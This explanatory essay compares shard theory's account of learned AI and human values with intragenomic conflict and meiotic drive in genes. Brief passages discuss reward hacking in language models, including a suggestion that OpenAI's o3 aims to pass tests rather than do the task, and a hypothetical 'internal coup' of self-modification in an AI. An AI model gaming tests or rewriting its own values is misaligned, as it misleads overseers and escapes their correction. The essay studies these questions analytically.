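# Value shards as competing factions, and the comparison with coalitions of genes

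## Shards, gene factions and the question that links them

Shard theory is an account of how a learning system, whether a human brain or an artificial neural network, comes to have values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who research AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), set it out in 2022. In their account, people and trained networks have many separate learned influences on their decisions, called shards, and the situation determines which are active. Neither needs a master goal. Evolutionary biologists describe genomes in a partly similar way. An organism's genes mostly cooperate in building it, but some spread in ways that harm the rest, and biologists have known of such cases for about a century.

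In both pictures, competing parts make up a whole that usually acts as one. It is less clear what happens to the parts over time, especially in minds. A person or machine that can think about its own values may also be able to rearrange them, and a developer can keep training a network after its first values have formed. In 2023 Daniel Filan interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP on whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Genomes are an old and well-studied comparison for that question, if they resemble minds in the relevant ways.

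### How a shard forms

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and then changes so that in similar situations it is more likely to repeat what it did before a high reward. The change depends on credit assignment, which identifies the earlier computations that contributed to the reward and strengthens them. In an artificial network, the training algorithm does this by adjusting the strengths of the connections between units. Pope and Turner think brains do something similar. In their view, the genome supplies some crude reward circuits, such as one that fires at the taste of sugar, and the brain learns most of the rest.

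Defenders of shard theory argue that the genome cannot supply values themselves, because a gene cannot refer to "juice" or "friend" in a brain that hasn't formed the concept yet. Heredity is an obvious difficulty for this argument. In twin studies, for example, genes explain part of the variation in political attitudes. Defenders reply that genes can influence learning without encoding any attitude, perhaps by altering how a brain region wires itself. That is plausible, but it also means that heritability figures alone cannot show whether genes encode values.

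The theory's main example is a baby with a juice pouch. The baby flails, happens to get the pouch to its mouth and tastes sugar, and the sugar circuit fires. Credit assignment strengthens whatever computations produced the movement. At this stage the baby has little more than a reflex to grab the pouch and drink when the pouch is in view.

Meanwhile the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will see and hear next, and in doing so it builds a world model, an internal picture of what is where. Suppose the world model places the juice behind the baby. The baby happens to turn round, sees the pouch, grabs it by reflex and tastes sugar. Credit assignment now strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing, and links the turning to the state of the world model at the time ("juice behind me"). After many such episodes the child has a collection of juice-related responses that draw on knowledge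 of things out of sight. Planning comes last, when an older child can imagine a course of action and predict where it leads. The juice-related responses now affect which of the imagined courses the child carries out. If the world model places juice in the kitchen, the child becomes more likely to walk there.

Pope and Turner call this kind of influence bidding. A shard bids for a plan when it raises the chance that the agent chooses the plan, and bids against it when it lowers that chance. The term is a metaphor and doesn't require an actual auction in the brain. Whether a shard is enough like an agent to deserve such language is a separate question. Bidding resembles a process in the brain of the lamprey, a jawless fish. Separate brain regions each drive one behaviour, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and the striatum releases the behaviour whose region sends the strongest signal while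 holding back the others. Shards, however, bid on whole plans, and no single shard has to win when one plan suits several of them, such as a trip to the playground with a juice pouch in the bag.

Pope and Turner define a value as a contextual influence on decision-making. A shard is a set of such influences that grew from similar past reinforcement and is most active in similar situations. A subshard is a part of a shard with its own activation conditions, so "if the pouch is in front of me, grab it" is a subshard of the juice-shard. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of friendship. A friend's smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet or telling a joke. This creates a friendship-shard that makes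 the person more likely to seek the friend's company when the friend is nearby.

This notion of value is very broad, and would include a preference for familiar routes home as well as lifelong loyalties. In the AXRP interview, Pope narrowed it somewhat. He said that values affect both which plans come to a person's mind and how the person ranks them. Someone who wonders how to get a woman out of a burning building thinks first of a fire crew, and hardly ever of an explosion that throws her body clear, although the explosion would satisfy the literal request. Pope distinguishes values from mere planning habits mostly by whether other people endorse them and whether the person endorses them on reflection. For example, most people want to still be good in ten years, but few would mind a pill that made them better at one programming language than at another.

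### Why the shard favours juice and not reward

Sugar reward built the juice-shard, but Pope and Turner think the shard bids for plans that the world model predicts will end in juice, rather than for sugar reward or the firing of the sugar circuit. On their account, credit assignment strengthened computations that ran before the reward, and these involved the concept of a juice pouch and the movements for grabbing one. No computation of the form "if this will fire my sugar circuit, do it" took part, so credit assignment could not strengthen one.

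*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the same argument at length about artificial agents. Turner's example is an evening of pizza with friends. The thoughts before the first bite are about the friends, the nearby shop, the wallet and the slice, so those thoughts become more likely next time. But if a person eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, credit assignment can strengthen that thought, and the person can drift towards caring about reward as such. Turner proposed separating the two cases by behaviour, since a reward optimizer reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

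A common objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward, and so should produce agents that aim at it. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly want other things. This refutes the claim that selecting for something must produce an agent that pursues it, but doesn't show how often selection does produce such an agent.

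Turner stated the argument for model-free policy gradients, a family of training methods in which the system learns directly which actions to favour, and allowed that trained agents might acquire weaker, secondary values around reward. Which shards form depends a good deal on which concepts the learner already has when the reward arrives. A baby wants juice long before it hears of reward circuits, but a language model has read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before any reinforcement begins. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner therefore took back part of the argument and rated reward-seeking as more likely than before, while still predicting that it would not arise spontaneously as a model's main aim. Some readers who replied thought it more likely than that, and one pointed to drug addiction in people. Another suggested that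 one of several shards in OpenAI's model o3 was something like a drive to solve "the task" as the tests measure it.

### Genes that gain at the expense of others

A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects how an organism develops or works, and an allele is one version of a gene. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass one to each gamete (an egg or sperm, for instance). When the two copies are different alleles, meiosis, the cell division that leads to gametes, normally gives each a 50% chance of entering a given gamete. Zanders (2022), in *What can we learn from selfish loci that break Mendel's law?*, compares genes that escape this rule to lawbreakers in a mostly law-abiding society. These genes are selfish genetic elements, which are genes or groups of genes that increase their own transmission in a way that disadvantages the rest of the genome.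 Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, add that such an element can spread even if it has no benefit for the organism or harms it.

A well-known example in house mice is the t-haplotype, a block of linked genes on chromosome 17. A male with one copy passes it to between 90% and 100% of his offspring because the block impairs the swimming of sperm that lack it, according to Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant. Genes can be said to have interests here, but only in the sense that some outcomes leave more copies of a gene in later generations. Gardner and Úbeda (2017), in *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, use this sense of interests to build a general theory. They treat each gene as if it were an agent that maximizes its inclusive fitness, which is roughly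 the number of copies it passes on through its bearer and its bearer's relatives. Intragenomic conflict occurs when different outcomes would be best for different genes in the same organism, whether those outcomes concern a trait of the organism or which genes it passes on.

In both halves of the comparison, a faction is a part of a larger system that gains from outcomes that other parts lose by, and that can influence those outcomes. The t-haplotype clearly fits this definition. Selfish genetic elements are common across the tree of life, yet ecologists predict foraging, mating and parental care very well by assuming that animals act as if to maximize their own fitness. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) starts from this puzzle and tests Egbert Leigh's explanation, which is that most genes share an interest in suppressing a selfish few and so act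 like a parliament.

### Five outcomes that "unified or divided" runs together

Suppose an agent begins with many shards, then reflects on them or undergoes more training. Do its values stay plural or consolidate into one goal? People often describe this as a choice between a divided agent and a unified one, but "unified" can mean more than one thing. Two definitions from economics help separate the meanings.

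An expected-utility maximizer is an agent with one fixed utility function $U$, which gives every possible outcome $o$ a number. For each action $a$ the agent could take, it weights those numbers by the probabilities of the outcomes,

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

and it always chooses an action for which the total is highest. Nothing here requires $U$ to be about one thing. It can add up juice, friendship and chess.

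A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, imagines an AI that people have trained with diamonds, in which one subshard favours looking at any diamonds nearby. When it activates, the AI goes to look and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more diamonds elsewhere. If the AI acquired the distant diamonds first and looked at the near ones afterwards, it would have more diamonds and the look as well, so no subshard would lose by the change. (This works only because the near diamonds stay where they are.)

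Such improvements are not always possible, even in theory. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) formalizes a small version of the problem. It models each member of a composite agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and defines an outcome's worth to a member as the logarithm of the probability that member assigns it. A weighted average of the distributions can never leave every member strictly better off, and with only two possible outcomes, no method of combining them can. With three or more outcomes, averaging the logarithms of the probabilities can leave every member strictly better off.

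Suppose a couple shares a car and drives to the same town every Saturday, one of them for the market and the other for the swimming pool. They have two goals that happen to require the same trip, but a neighbour who watched the car take the same route for a year might well conclude that the household has only one. Then the pool closes, and the nearest alternative is in another town.

The couple may be in standing conflict, arguing again each week with a result that depends on who slept badly or who has the keys. The counterpart in shard theory is an agent that follows whichever shard the situation activates most strongly and sometimes turns back halfway, as the diamond AI in effect did when it stopped to look.

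Or they may agree to take turns. Each still has the old goal, but both keep to the rule because they expect to do better that way than by quarrelling. This is a lasting coalition with agreed rules. The pair can be perfectly predictable without having a joint ranking of Saturdays, since each week's choice depends on whose turn it is as well as on what the two towns offer.

A more calculating couple might set permanent weights, say 0.6 for swimming and 0.4 for the market, and each week pick the town with the highest weighted score. If the old town rates 2 for swimming and 10 for its market, it scores 5.2. The new one, at 9 and 1, scores 5.8, so they go there. With this compromise utility function, the pair has become an expected-utility maximizer. They have nothing left to negotiate, and both original values are still in the formula. The agent in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* reaches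 this state through what Turner calls a values handshake, an agreement among its values to follow one joint policy. The new policy takes into account quantities including diamonds acquired, seconds spent near diamonds, increments of power and victories in games.

Takeover is a cruder outcome, in which some shards gain control and the rest stop affecting what the agent does. Turner also considers this possibility, calling it an "internal coup", in which some shards bid for a rapid self-modification that shifts the balance of influence in their favour. The resulting agent may be an excellent expected-utility maximizer, but its utility function leaves out most of what the agent used to value.

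The last possibility is that the old values are absorbed into a simpler one, with no winner. The couple might come to see the market and the pool as two instances of something they now care about more, a good day out together, and one Saturday they go walking in a forest instead. In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo describes this process as an agent coming to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. A milder example is the person whose many separate worries about damage to nature turn into an identity as an environmentalist. Some of the old content can be lost in the process, which is why Ngo contrasts the pull towards simplicity with what he calls conservatism, the preservation of the values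 and goals the agent already has. People seem to feel the pull unevenly, since many try to systematize their morals but hardly anyone tries to systematize a taste in food.

An agent can become an expected-utility maximizer through compromise, takeover or absorption, so we couldn't tell from its choices, even if they were perfectly consistent, how many of its original values had survived. Nor could we tell from Saturdays when both goals lead to the same town. The informative cases are those where the goals favor different choices, as they did when the pool closed. For a trained network, someone usually has to construct these cases.

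Lasting pluralism is the outcome in which several values keep separate influence after reflection and further training. It includes the coalition, and also standing conflict if the conflict never ends. The compromise utility function is harder to classify, because every value in it still counts but has a fixed weight, so none can gain influence when circumstances change.

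## How genes with conflicting interests build one organism

A gene can do nothing on its own. Leigh's *Levels of Selection, Potential Conflicts, and Their Resolution* compares a lone gene to a fragment of a computer program without the rest of the program or a machine to run it. Nearly every gene in a mouse depends on the mouse surviving and breeding. The genes therefore have little to conflict over in traits such as finding food or avoiding cats, because anything that makes the mouse worse at these things equally harms all its genes' chances of being passed on. Much of an organism's unity therefore needs no enforcement. Conflict arises over a smaller set of traits, such as the sex ratio of the offspring or help for relatives, and over which genes get into the eggs and sperm. In these cases, some genes can reach the next generation in ways that others can't.

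### What counts as conflict within a genome

Gardner and Úbeda's theory gives an exact test. Take a small change in some trait, and ask what it does to the inclusive fitness of one gene, $a$, in the organism:

$$\Delta H_a = \sum_j \Delta\alpha_{aj}\, r_{aj}$$

Here $j$ runs over the organism and everyone else the change affects, including offspring. $\Delta\alpha_{aj}$ is the change's average effect on individual $j$'s reproductive success, given the kinds of bodies in which the gene occurs, and $r_{aj}$ is relatedness, roughly how likely $j$ is to carry a copy of the gene. Two genes in one organism conflict over the change if the sum is positive for one and negative for the other.

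Sex chromosomes provide a simple example of conflict between genes in one body. A male mammal passes his X chromosome to every daughter and no son, while a gene on one of his autosomes (the chromosomes other than X and Y) has an even chance of reaching any given child. Suppose some extra care for his daughters would add 1 unit to their reproductive success and take 0.7 from his own. For a gene on the X, the net effect is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so more care would leave more copies of it. For an autosomal gene, the net effect is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so more care would leave fewer copies. Gardner and Úbeda call this destination conflict, because the genes differ in where their copies are going.

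Origin conflict arises when genes in the same organism came from different places. If females mate with many males, a male's siblings through his mother usually have other fathers. Such a sibling carries a copy of his X-linked gene with probability 1/2 and of his autosomal gene with probability 1/4, so help that lowers his fitness by 0.4 and raises the sibling's by 1 is good for the X-linked gene and bad for the autosomal one. In situation conflict, relatedness is the same but a trait's average effect differs between genes. For example, two thirds of X chromosomes are in females, so a risky ornament that attracts mates only for males benefits X-linked genes less often than autosomal ones.

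In this theory, a gene is a particular piece of DNA in a particular body, not an allele that many bodies share. Two identical sequences in one mouse can therefore conflict if one came from its mother and the other from its father. To find where interests differ, theorists suppose that each gene in turn has full control of a trait. This method doesn't predict which gene will prevail, since that depends on which mutations arise and how fast they spread.

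### The arithmetic of a driving allele

Meiotic drive, in which an allele enters more than half of the gametes, is the simplest conflict to put into numbers. Suppose the driving allele is rare, so that almost every carrier has just one copy. In a population of constant size the average individual leaves two offspring, and fair meiosis puts the copy into half of them, so each copy replaces itself once. Now let carriers leave a fraction $c$ fewer offspring, and let the allele enter a fraction $k$ of those. Each copy then leaves

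$$2k(1-c)$$

copies in the next generation. With $k = 0.9$ and $c = 0.2$ this comes to 1.44. As long as it stays rare, the allele becomes about 38 times as common in ten generations, although every carrier loses a fifth of its offspring. If a suppressor then restores fair meiosis without repairing the other damage, $k$ falls to 0.5 and the result is 0.8. Ten generations later the allele has about a tenth of its former frequency.

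A rare driver spreads whenever $c$ is below $1 - 1/(2k)$. At $k = 0.9$, it can spread even if it reduces its carriers' offspring by up to 44%. At $k = 0.5$, the limit is zero. Many drivers work in only one sex, which slows their spread. A driver that enters 90% of a male's sperm but only half of a female's eggs has an average $k$ of 0.7, and at $c = 0.2$ it multiplies by 1.12 each generation.

The formula stops working once the driver is common, because many individuals then inherit two copies. *Mendel's First Law* (Veller, 2022) models a driver that reduces fitness by $s$ in these individuals only. A carrier with one copy passes it to a fraction $(1+\delta)/2$ of its gametes, where $\delta$ is the strength of drive. If $p$ is the driver's share of all copies at its place in the genome, a copy of the driver multiplies on average by $1 + \delta - p\delta - ps$, and a copy of the rival allele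 by $1 - p\delta$. These are equal when $p = \delta/s$, and the driver settles at that share. For $\delta = 0.05$ and $s = 0.1$, it makes up half of the copies, and the population's average fitness stays 2.5% lower than without the driver. So a selfish element can persist without taking over, even when nothing suppresses it.

### Leigh's argument

Scott and West trace the phrase "parliament of genes" to Leigh's 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*. Leigh argued that fair meiosis is in the common interest of the genome, because when every allele has an equal chance of entering a gamete, an allele can spread only by benefiting its carriers, and this also benefits the other genes they carry.

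A driver can spread even while it harms its carriers. Genes elsewhere in the genome share the harm but not the extra transmission, so selection favours a mutation in any of them that silences the driver. These genes also far outnumber those that gain from the drive, so a silencing mutation has many more places to arise. Leigh concluded that the majority will usually suppress drivers, and that organisms will look designed for their own reproduction even though selfish elements keep appearing.

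In a passage Veller quotes, Leigh wrote that the majority "will combine against any member which pursues its selfish advantage". The political language can mislead, since the genes make no agreement. A suppressor spreads only if its own copies do better than the alternatives. Veller explains that they do because a parent with an active suppressor passes the harmful driver to fewer of its offspring, so the offspring that inherit the suppressor are fitter than average. This works even if the suppressor and the driver are on different chromosomes.

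A suppressor close to the driver's position can have more to gain. If it sits beside the rival allele, drive is directed against the suppressor's own copies, and it escapes this by silencing the driver. Veller calculated that a new unlinked suppressor has about $2\delta$ times the chance of establishing itself that a tightly linked one has, which for weak drive is much less than 1. But there are more unlinked genes. In a simplified genome of $n$ equal chromosomes with no exchange between them, suppression is more likely to come from an unlinked gene if

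$$n > 1 + \frac{1}{2\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ that takes more than 11 chromosomes, while for $\delta = 0.4$ three are enough. Leigh's majority is thus the likely source of suppressors against strong drivers. Against weak drivers in species with few chromosomes, suppression will more often come from genes linked to the driver, which Veller calls the party, than from the parliament. Linked genes are less reliable, though, because theorists have shown that selection on them can favour more distortion as well as less, whereas selection on unlinked genes always favours a return to fairness.

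### Testing the argument with models

Leigh showed that a suppressor could spread. Scott and West built their models to address a harder problem, whether suppressors keep up with selfish elements that are also evolving. The models start with a trait that has a best value for the individual, and a "trait distorter", a gene that increases its own transmission by shifting the trait away from that value. A larger shift increases both the gene's transmission and the harm to the individual. The distorter invades under the same condition as above, $2k(1-c) > 1$, and without suppression it goes to fixation, replacing the alternative allele entirely.

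They then add a suppressor on another chromosome, which silences the distorter at a cost $c_s$ to the individual. Once the distorter is fixed, everyone without the suppressor has fitness $1 - c$ and everyone with it has $1 - c_s$. A rare suppressor therefore multiplies each generation by

$$\frac{1-c_s}{1-c},$$

and it spreads if suppression costs less than the distortion. With $c = 0.2$ and $c_s = 0.02$ it multiplies by 1.225. As it becomes common, the distorter loses its advantage and disappears from the population.

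It follows that weak distorters persist and strong ones do not, and that stronger distorters usually disappear sooner. The harm from an unsuppressed distorter is at most about the cost of suppressing it. Scott and West expect that cost to be small, since cells can often silence a gene by destroying the RNA copies made from it. (The limit applies to each distorter separately, so many weak ones acting on different traits could still add up.)

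In the model, selfish elements evolve towards stronger distortion even when weaker distortion would not provoke suppression. For example, a mild distorter with $k = 0.55$ and $c = 0.01$ multiplies by 1.089 when rare, while a mutant version with $k = 0.9$ and $c = 0.2$ multiplies by 1.44. If suppression lowers fitness by 0.05, a suppressor can spread against the mutant but not against the mild version. The mutant still replaces the mild version before any suppressor has spread, because selection acts on current transmission, which a suppressor that has yet to arise can't affect. In Scott and West's simulations, distorters grew stronger, suppressors spread in response, and the distorters then vanished.

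The same pattern appeared in three more realistic models:

- A gene on the X chromosome kills sperm that carry a Y, so that its male carriers father mostly daughters. In an early version of this model, daughters exceeded 60% of offspring only if suppression cost more than a 15–35% loss of viability.
- A gene on a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that moves between bacteria, makes its host secrete a substance that benefits neighbouring cells. The plasmid spreads among those neighbours, so the gene has relatives there even when the genes on the bacterial chromosome have none.
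- A gene that is active only when it comes from the mother makes its carrier help individuals related through the mother, at a level that is too costly from the point of view of most other genes.

Scott and West also dropped the assumption that suppressors always arise quickly. They divided the genome into the "cabal", the genes that would gain from a given distortion, and the "commonwealth", the rest of the genome. Let $\theta$ be the cabal's share of the genome. If distorters and suppressors arise equally often per gene, the average distortion over time is roughly the full distortion multiplied by $\theta/(1-\theta)$. Each distorter is active until its suppressor appears, and when the cabal is small, that wait is short compared with the wait for the next distorter. Genome size and mutation rate cancel out because increasing either one makes distorters and suppressors arise faster by the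 same factor.

Real cabals tend to be small. Scott and West put $\theta$ at about 0.001 for the genes on a fruit fly's Y chromosome, and at about 0.04 for the genes in women that would gain from a surplus of daughters. At 0.04, the average distortion is about 4% of its maximum. That figure assumes that suppressors evolve as easily as distorters. If suppressors arose a tenth as often, the same formula would give about 40%.

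Results from flies mostly fit the models. In wild populations of *Drosophila simulans*, stronger sex-ratio distortion is associated with stronger suppression, and in experiments on two fly species, suppression evolved in response to a driving X. However, the models leave out drivers that gain transmission without altering any trait of the organism, for example by sabotaging rival sperm. Scott and West argue that these drivers do not favour changing traits in a particular direction, and that selection across the whole genome, including the driver, favours reducing the harm they cause. This seems a sound defence of the view that organisms look well designed, but it means the models provide little information about how often such drivers escape suppression.

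### How recombination breaks up alliances

A selfish genetic element would be harder to suppress if other genes helped it spread. Recombination, the exchange of segments between the two copies of a chromosome when eggs and sperm form, makes such cooperation difficult. Gradient training of neural networks has no obvious counterpart to recombination.

Many drivers that kill sperm need at least two parts, a gene that does the killing and a stretch of DNA that protects the driver's own chromosome. If the two lie some distance apart, recombination can produce a chromosome with the killer and no protection. *Novel patterns of expression and recruitment of new genes on the t-haplotype* calls these suicide chromosomes, because they disable the sperm that carry them. A helper on another chromosome ends up in half of the surviving sperm whether it helped or not, so it bears its share of the harm and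 gains no transmission. Selection therefore favours only helpers that lie close to the driver, which keeps most factions small and local.

The mouse t-haplotype overcame this through inversions, which are stretches of chromosome that have flipped end to end. An inverted stretch hardly recombines with the normal version, so the genes inside it stay together. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers describes the t-haplotype as the product of roughly 3 million years of such additions. He counts four inversions, while Presgraves and colleagues count five. The haplotype now has at least four driving genes and one that protects it from them.

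The lack of recombination that keeps such an alliance stable also makes selection less effective at removing harmful mutations. Kelemen and Vicoso (2017), in *Complex History and Differentiation Patterns of the t-Haplotype, a Mouse Meiotic Driver*, found an excess of protein-altering mutations on the t-haplotype. The excess was smaller in regions where rare exchanges with the normal chromosome had recently brought in new sequence.

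Drivers persist more easily on sex chromosomes because the X and Y barely recombine. According to Presgraves and colleagues, biologists have identified more than 20 independent drivers on the sex chromosomes of *Drosophila* flies and only one on an autosome. Part of this difference is an artefact of detection, because fly breeders will notice a brood of daughters, while autosomal drive has no such visible sign.

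### Conflicts that suppression has not ended

The t-haplotype also fits Leigh's argument poorly. It is probably 1.5 to 2 million years old, and up to about 30% of individuals carry it in some mouse populations, yet researchers have found no clear suppressor in decades of study. Its spread is limited mainly because mice with two copies die or are sterile. Females mating with several males may also limit it. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* links this behaviour to a decline of the t-haplotype in a wild population. A male carrier disables about half of his own sperm, which puts him at a disadvantage when they must compete with another male's.

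A driving X chromosome called SR, in the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, is even harder to reconcile with the argument because it distorts the sex ratio, as do the drivers that Scott and West modelled. Males with SR father only daughters. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019) report in *Ancient gene drives* that SR is more than a million years old. Its frequency falls from about 30% near the Mexican border to zero in the northern United States, and they report that this pattern has hardly changed in 80 years. Large surveys in four different decades found no suppression.

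Price and colleagues consider several explanations. SR seems to harm the flies enough for selection to favour suppressors, and the species can evolve them, because one of its subspecies has completely suppressed a younger driver. They lean towards the idea that SR has become too complex to suppress. Its inversions hold more than 2,100 genes together, and over a long arms race it may have collected defences against many past suppressors. But they also raise the good objection that defences against suppressors that no longer exist should decay, or fitter versions of SR without them should take over.

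The genetics of imprinting show another way in which conflict can last. An imprinted gene is active or silent depending on which parent it came from. In mice, for example, the father's copy of the growth gene *Igf2* is active in the young and promotes growth, while the mother's copy of another gene, *Grb10*, restrains it. The leading theory explains this as origin conflict. If a female has young by several males, her offspring share her genes with one another but often not their fathers' genes. A gene from the mother then has a probability of 1/2 of being in a given littermate with a different father, and a gene from the father has a probability of 0. The father's gene gains if the young animal takes more from its mother, even at the expense of such littermates, and the mother's gene gains from more restraint. (Whether such conflicts reach as far as human motives is a separate matter.)

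A gene's maternal and paternal copies can have different interests even though both go through a fair meiosis, so fairness isn't enough to give all genes the same interests, though the first step of Leigh's argument might suggest it is. An imprinting conflict may not show in the organism, because the average of the trait values that the two copies favor is the best value for the individual, and opposing genes can hold the trait near it. But Gardner and Úbeda note that the opposing genes may become more and more active, which makes the trait fragile, because a mutation that disables one side leaves the other unopposed. They give Prader–Willi syndrome, a human genetic disorder, as an example of the greater harm that mutations in such genes can do.

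### Conflict under a normal surface

Plants also have a conflict between the genes in their mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy, and the genes in the nucleus. Most flowering plants make both seeds and pollen, but mitochondria usually pass only through the seeds. A mitochondrial gene that stops pollen production gains if the plant then makes even slightly more seed. A nuclear gene with the same effect would gain only if seed production more than doubled, because on average half of its transmission is through pollen. The result is cytoplasmic male sterility, a failure to make working pollen that plants inherit from the mother. It occurs in more than 150 species, according to *MutS HOMOLOG1 silencing mediates ORF220 substoichiometric shifting and causes male sterility*.

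As male-sterile plants multiply, pollen becomes scarce, and nuclear genes that restore pollen production gain an advantage. *In vivo functional analysis of a nuclear restorer PPR protein* describes this as an arms race that has run through much of the history of flowering plants. In some species the conflict is visible because female plants grow among plants with both sexes. In others every plant makes normal pollen, and the sterility gene's effect appears only when a breeder crosses distant strains and separates the gene from its restorer, as *Comparative genomic analysis of the compound Brassica napus Rf locus* explains.

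Crosses between fly species likewise separate drivers from their suppressors, producing skewed sex ratios from parents that showed none. In one of the best understood pairs, found in *Drosophila simulans*, the driver *Dox* can push the share of daughters above 80%, but a suppressor, *Nmy*, gives most males normal broods. *Nmy* is an altered copy of *Dox* that produces small RNAs, which lead the cell to destroy the driver's messenger RNA. Such findings recall an idea that Veller attributes to the biologist Bell, that Mendel's fair ratios might come from distorting alleles that nearly balance one another on every chromosome. The known cases fall well short of that, but they show that a driver can be present even when the ratio is fair.

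Biologists have watched some of this suppression happen. Over about two decades, another driving X in *Drosophila simulans*, called *Paris*, spread from southeast Africa as far as Egypt and made one population after another strongly female-biased. Price and colleagues describe how suppressors followed within a few years and restored the sex ratio in each place, while the driver spread to new areas. Both were still spreading when they wrote.

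Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, studied a driver in another fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. The driver kills sperm that carry a particular stretch of repeated DNA. To learn why it stays rare, they surveyed 90 strains from a natural population. They found widespread suppressors elsewhere in the genome, which let sperm with the target DNA survive. Most of the flies had kept the target DNA, although losing it would also have protected them from the driver.

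## Whether conflicts between genes become conflicts of motive

Genes help to build the brain, so gene factions and competing values might be literally connected. If genes from the mother and genes from the father strengthened different desires, a person's inner conflict could be a conflict between those genes. William Hamilton, the biologist who developed the theory of inclusive fitness, suggested in 1987 that this might be some comfort when "the bitterness of a civil war" seems to break out inside us. Trivers has said that people "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". The evolutionary biologist David Haig developed the idea in the most detail, and the philosopher David Spurrett, in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* (2016), examined whether it follows from the genetics.

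### Haig's route from relatives to motives

Haig (2006), in *Intrapersonal conflict*, starts from William James's observation that most decisions take no effort, but in some we keep both alternatives in view and feel what we lose by giving one up. It is puzzling that some choices are so hard if natural selection designed the brain to maximize fitness, because a computer built for that purpose would simply score each option and choose the highest.

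Haig offered three explanations of inner conflict, each of which could be true of different cases. The conflict may be only apparent, it may reflect limits on how well natural selection can design a brain, or it may be real disagreement "over ultimate ends between different agents that contribute to mental activity". The argument for real disagreement is that genes can differ in their relatedness to other individuals, so different behaviours can be best for different genes, and the activity of those genes in the brain could then produce competing motives.

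Haig (2002), in *Genomic Imprinting*, adapts a story about the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane, who supposedly said he would die for more than two brothers or more than eight cousins. Suppose Haldane could save three half-brothers, his mother's sons by other men, by dying. They can share the genes he got from his mother but not those he got from his father, so his death would destroy one copy of a gene from either parent, but save on average one and a half copies if the gene came from his mother and none if it came from his father. If helping a half-brother on the mother's side lowers the helper's fitness by $C$ and raises the half-brother's by $B$, a gene from the mother gains when $B > 2C$, and a gene from the father never gains. A gene that acted in the same way whichever parent it came from would gain only when $B > 4C$.

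Natural selection can therefore favour different behaviour depending on a gene's parent of origin, but only towards certain people. According to Haig's *Genomic Imprinting and the Evolutionary Psychology of Human Kinship* (2011), the conflict does not affect dealings with strangers or with one's own children, to whom both sets of genes are equally related. It is most extreme in a child's dealings with its parents, where the genes from each parent favour greater demands on the other. So a "maternal self", if there were one, would not be more considerate in general. Haig expects the conflict to intensify when parents separate and find new partners, because the mother's later children then do not inherit the first father's genes.

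This can affect behaviour only if genes act differently depending on which parent they came from, as imprinted genes do. Imprinted genes also affect the brain. In experiments published in 1996, Barry Keverne and colleagues studied mouse embryos that contained a mixture of ordinary cells and cells whose genes all came from one parent. Cells with only maternal genes contributed heavily to the cortex, striatum and hippocampus but little to the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and other basic drives. Cells with only paternal genes were more common in the hypothalamus and did not accumulate in the cortex.

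Haig speculated that this division might correspond roughly to the old one between reason and passion. Indecision could then be a kind of political argument between parts of the brain with different agendas. He called this idea very speculative in 2002, and in 2006 he wrote that too little was known about the genes involved for anything but "wild speculations". By 2011 he had suggested, more specifically, that adolescents might experience some of these conflicts when deciding where to live and whom to marry, since such choices can benefit one side of the family more than the other.

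### How much a baby cries

Spurrett accepts that genes from the two parents can have different interests, and he grants for the sake of argument that imprinted genes affect behaviour. He objects to the further inference that genes with opposing effects on brain development produce a mind with competing motives. His example is an infant's crying, which gets it more milk and care from its mother.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that crying at level $x$ raises the infant's own fitness by $10x - x^2/2$, and costs its mother's later children, all by other men, a total of $8x$. A gene with probability $r$ of being in each of those children does best when

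$$10x - \frac{x^2}{2} - 8rx$$

is as large as possible, which happens at $x = 10 - 8r$. For a gene from the father, $r$ is 0 and the best level is 10. For a gene from the mother, $r$ is 1/2 and the best level is 6. A gene that acted alike from either parent would have an $r$ of 1/4 and do best at 8.

Suppose the father's copy of one gene increases crying and the mother's copy of another reduces it. The infant ends up with some tendency to cry, say 7, when 8 would serve the genome as a whole. In one sense, the infant's behaviour is then inconsistent with its genes' joint interest. But the behaviour itself can still be consistent, because the infant can cry at the same degree of hunger every day. Spurrett thinks that Haig's argument conflates these two kinds of inconsistency. Haig answers the objection that people should evolve a consistent set of genetic biases by saying that they need not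 if their genes are in conflict. That shows only that the biases may not serve the whole genome, and they may still be consistent with one another.

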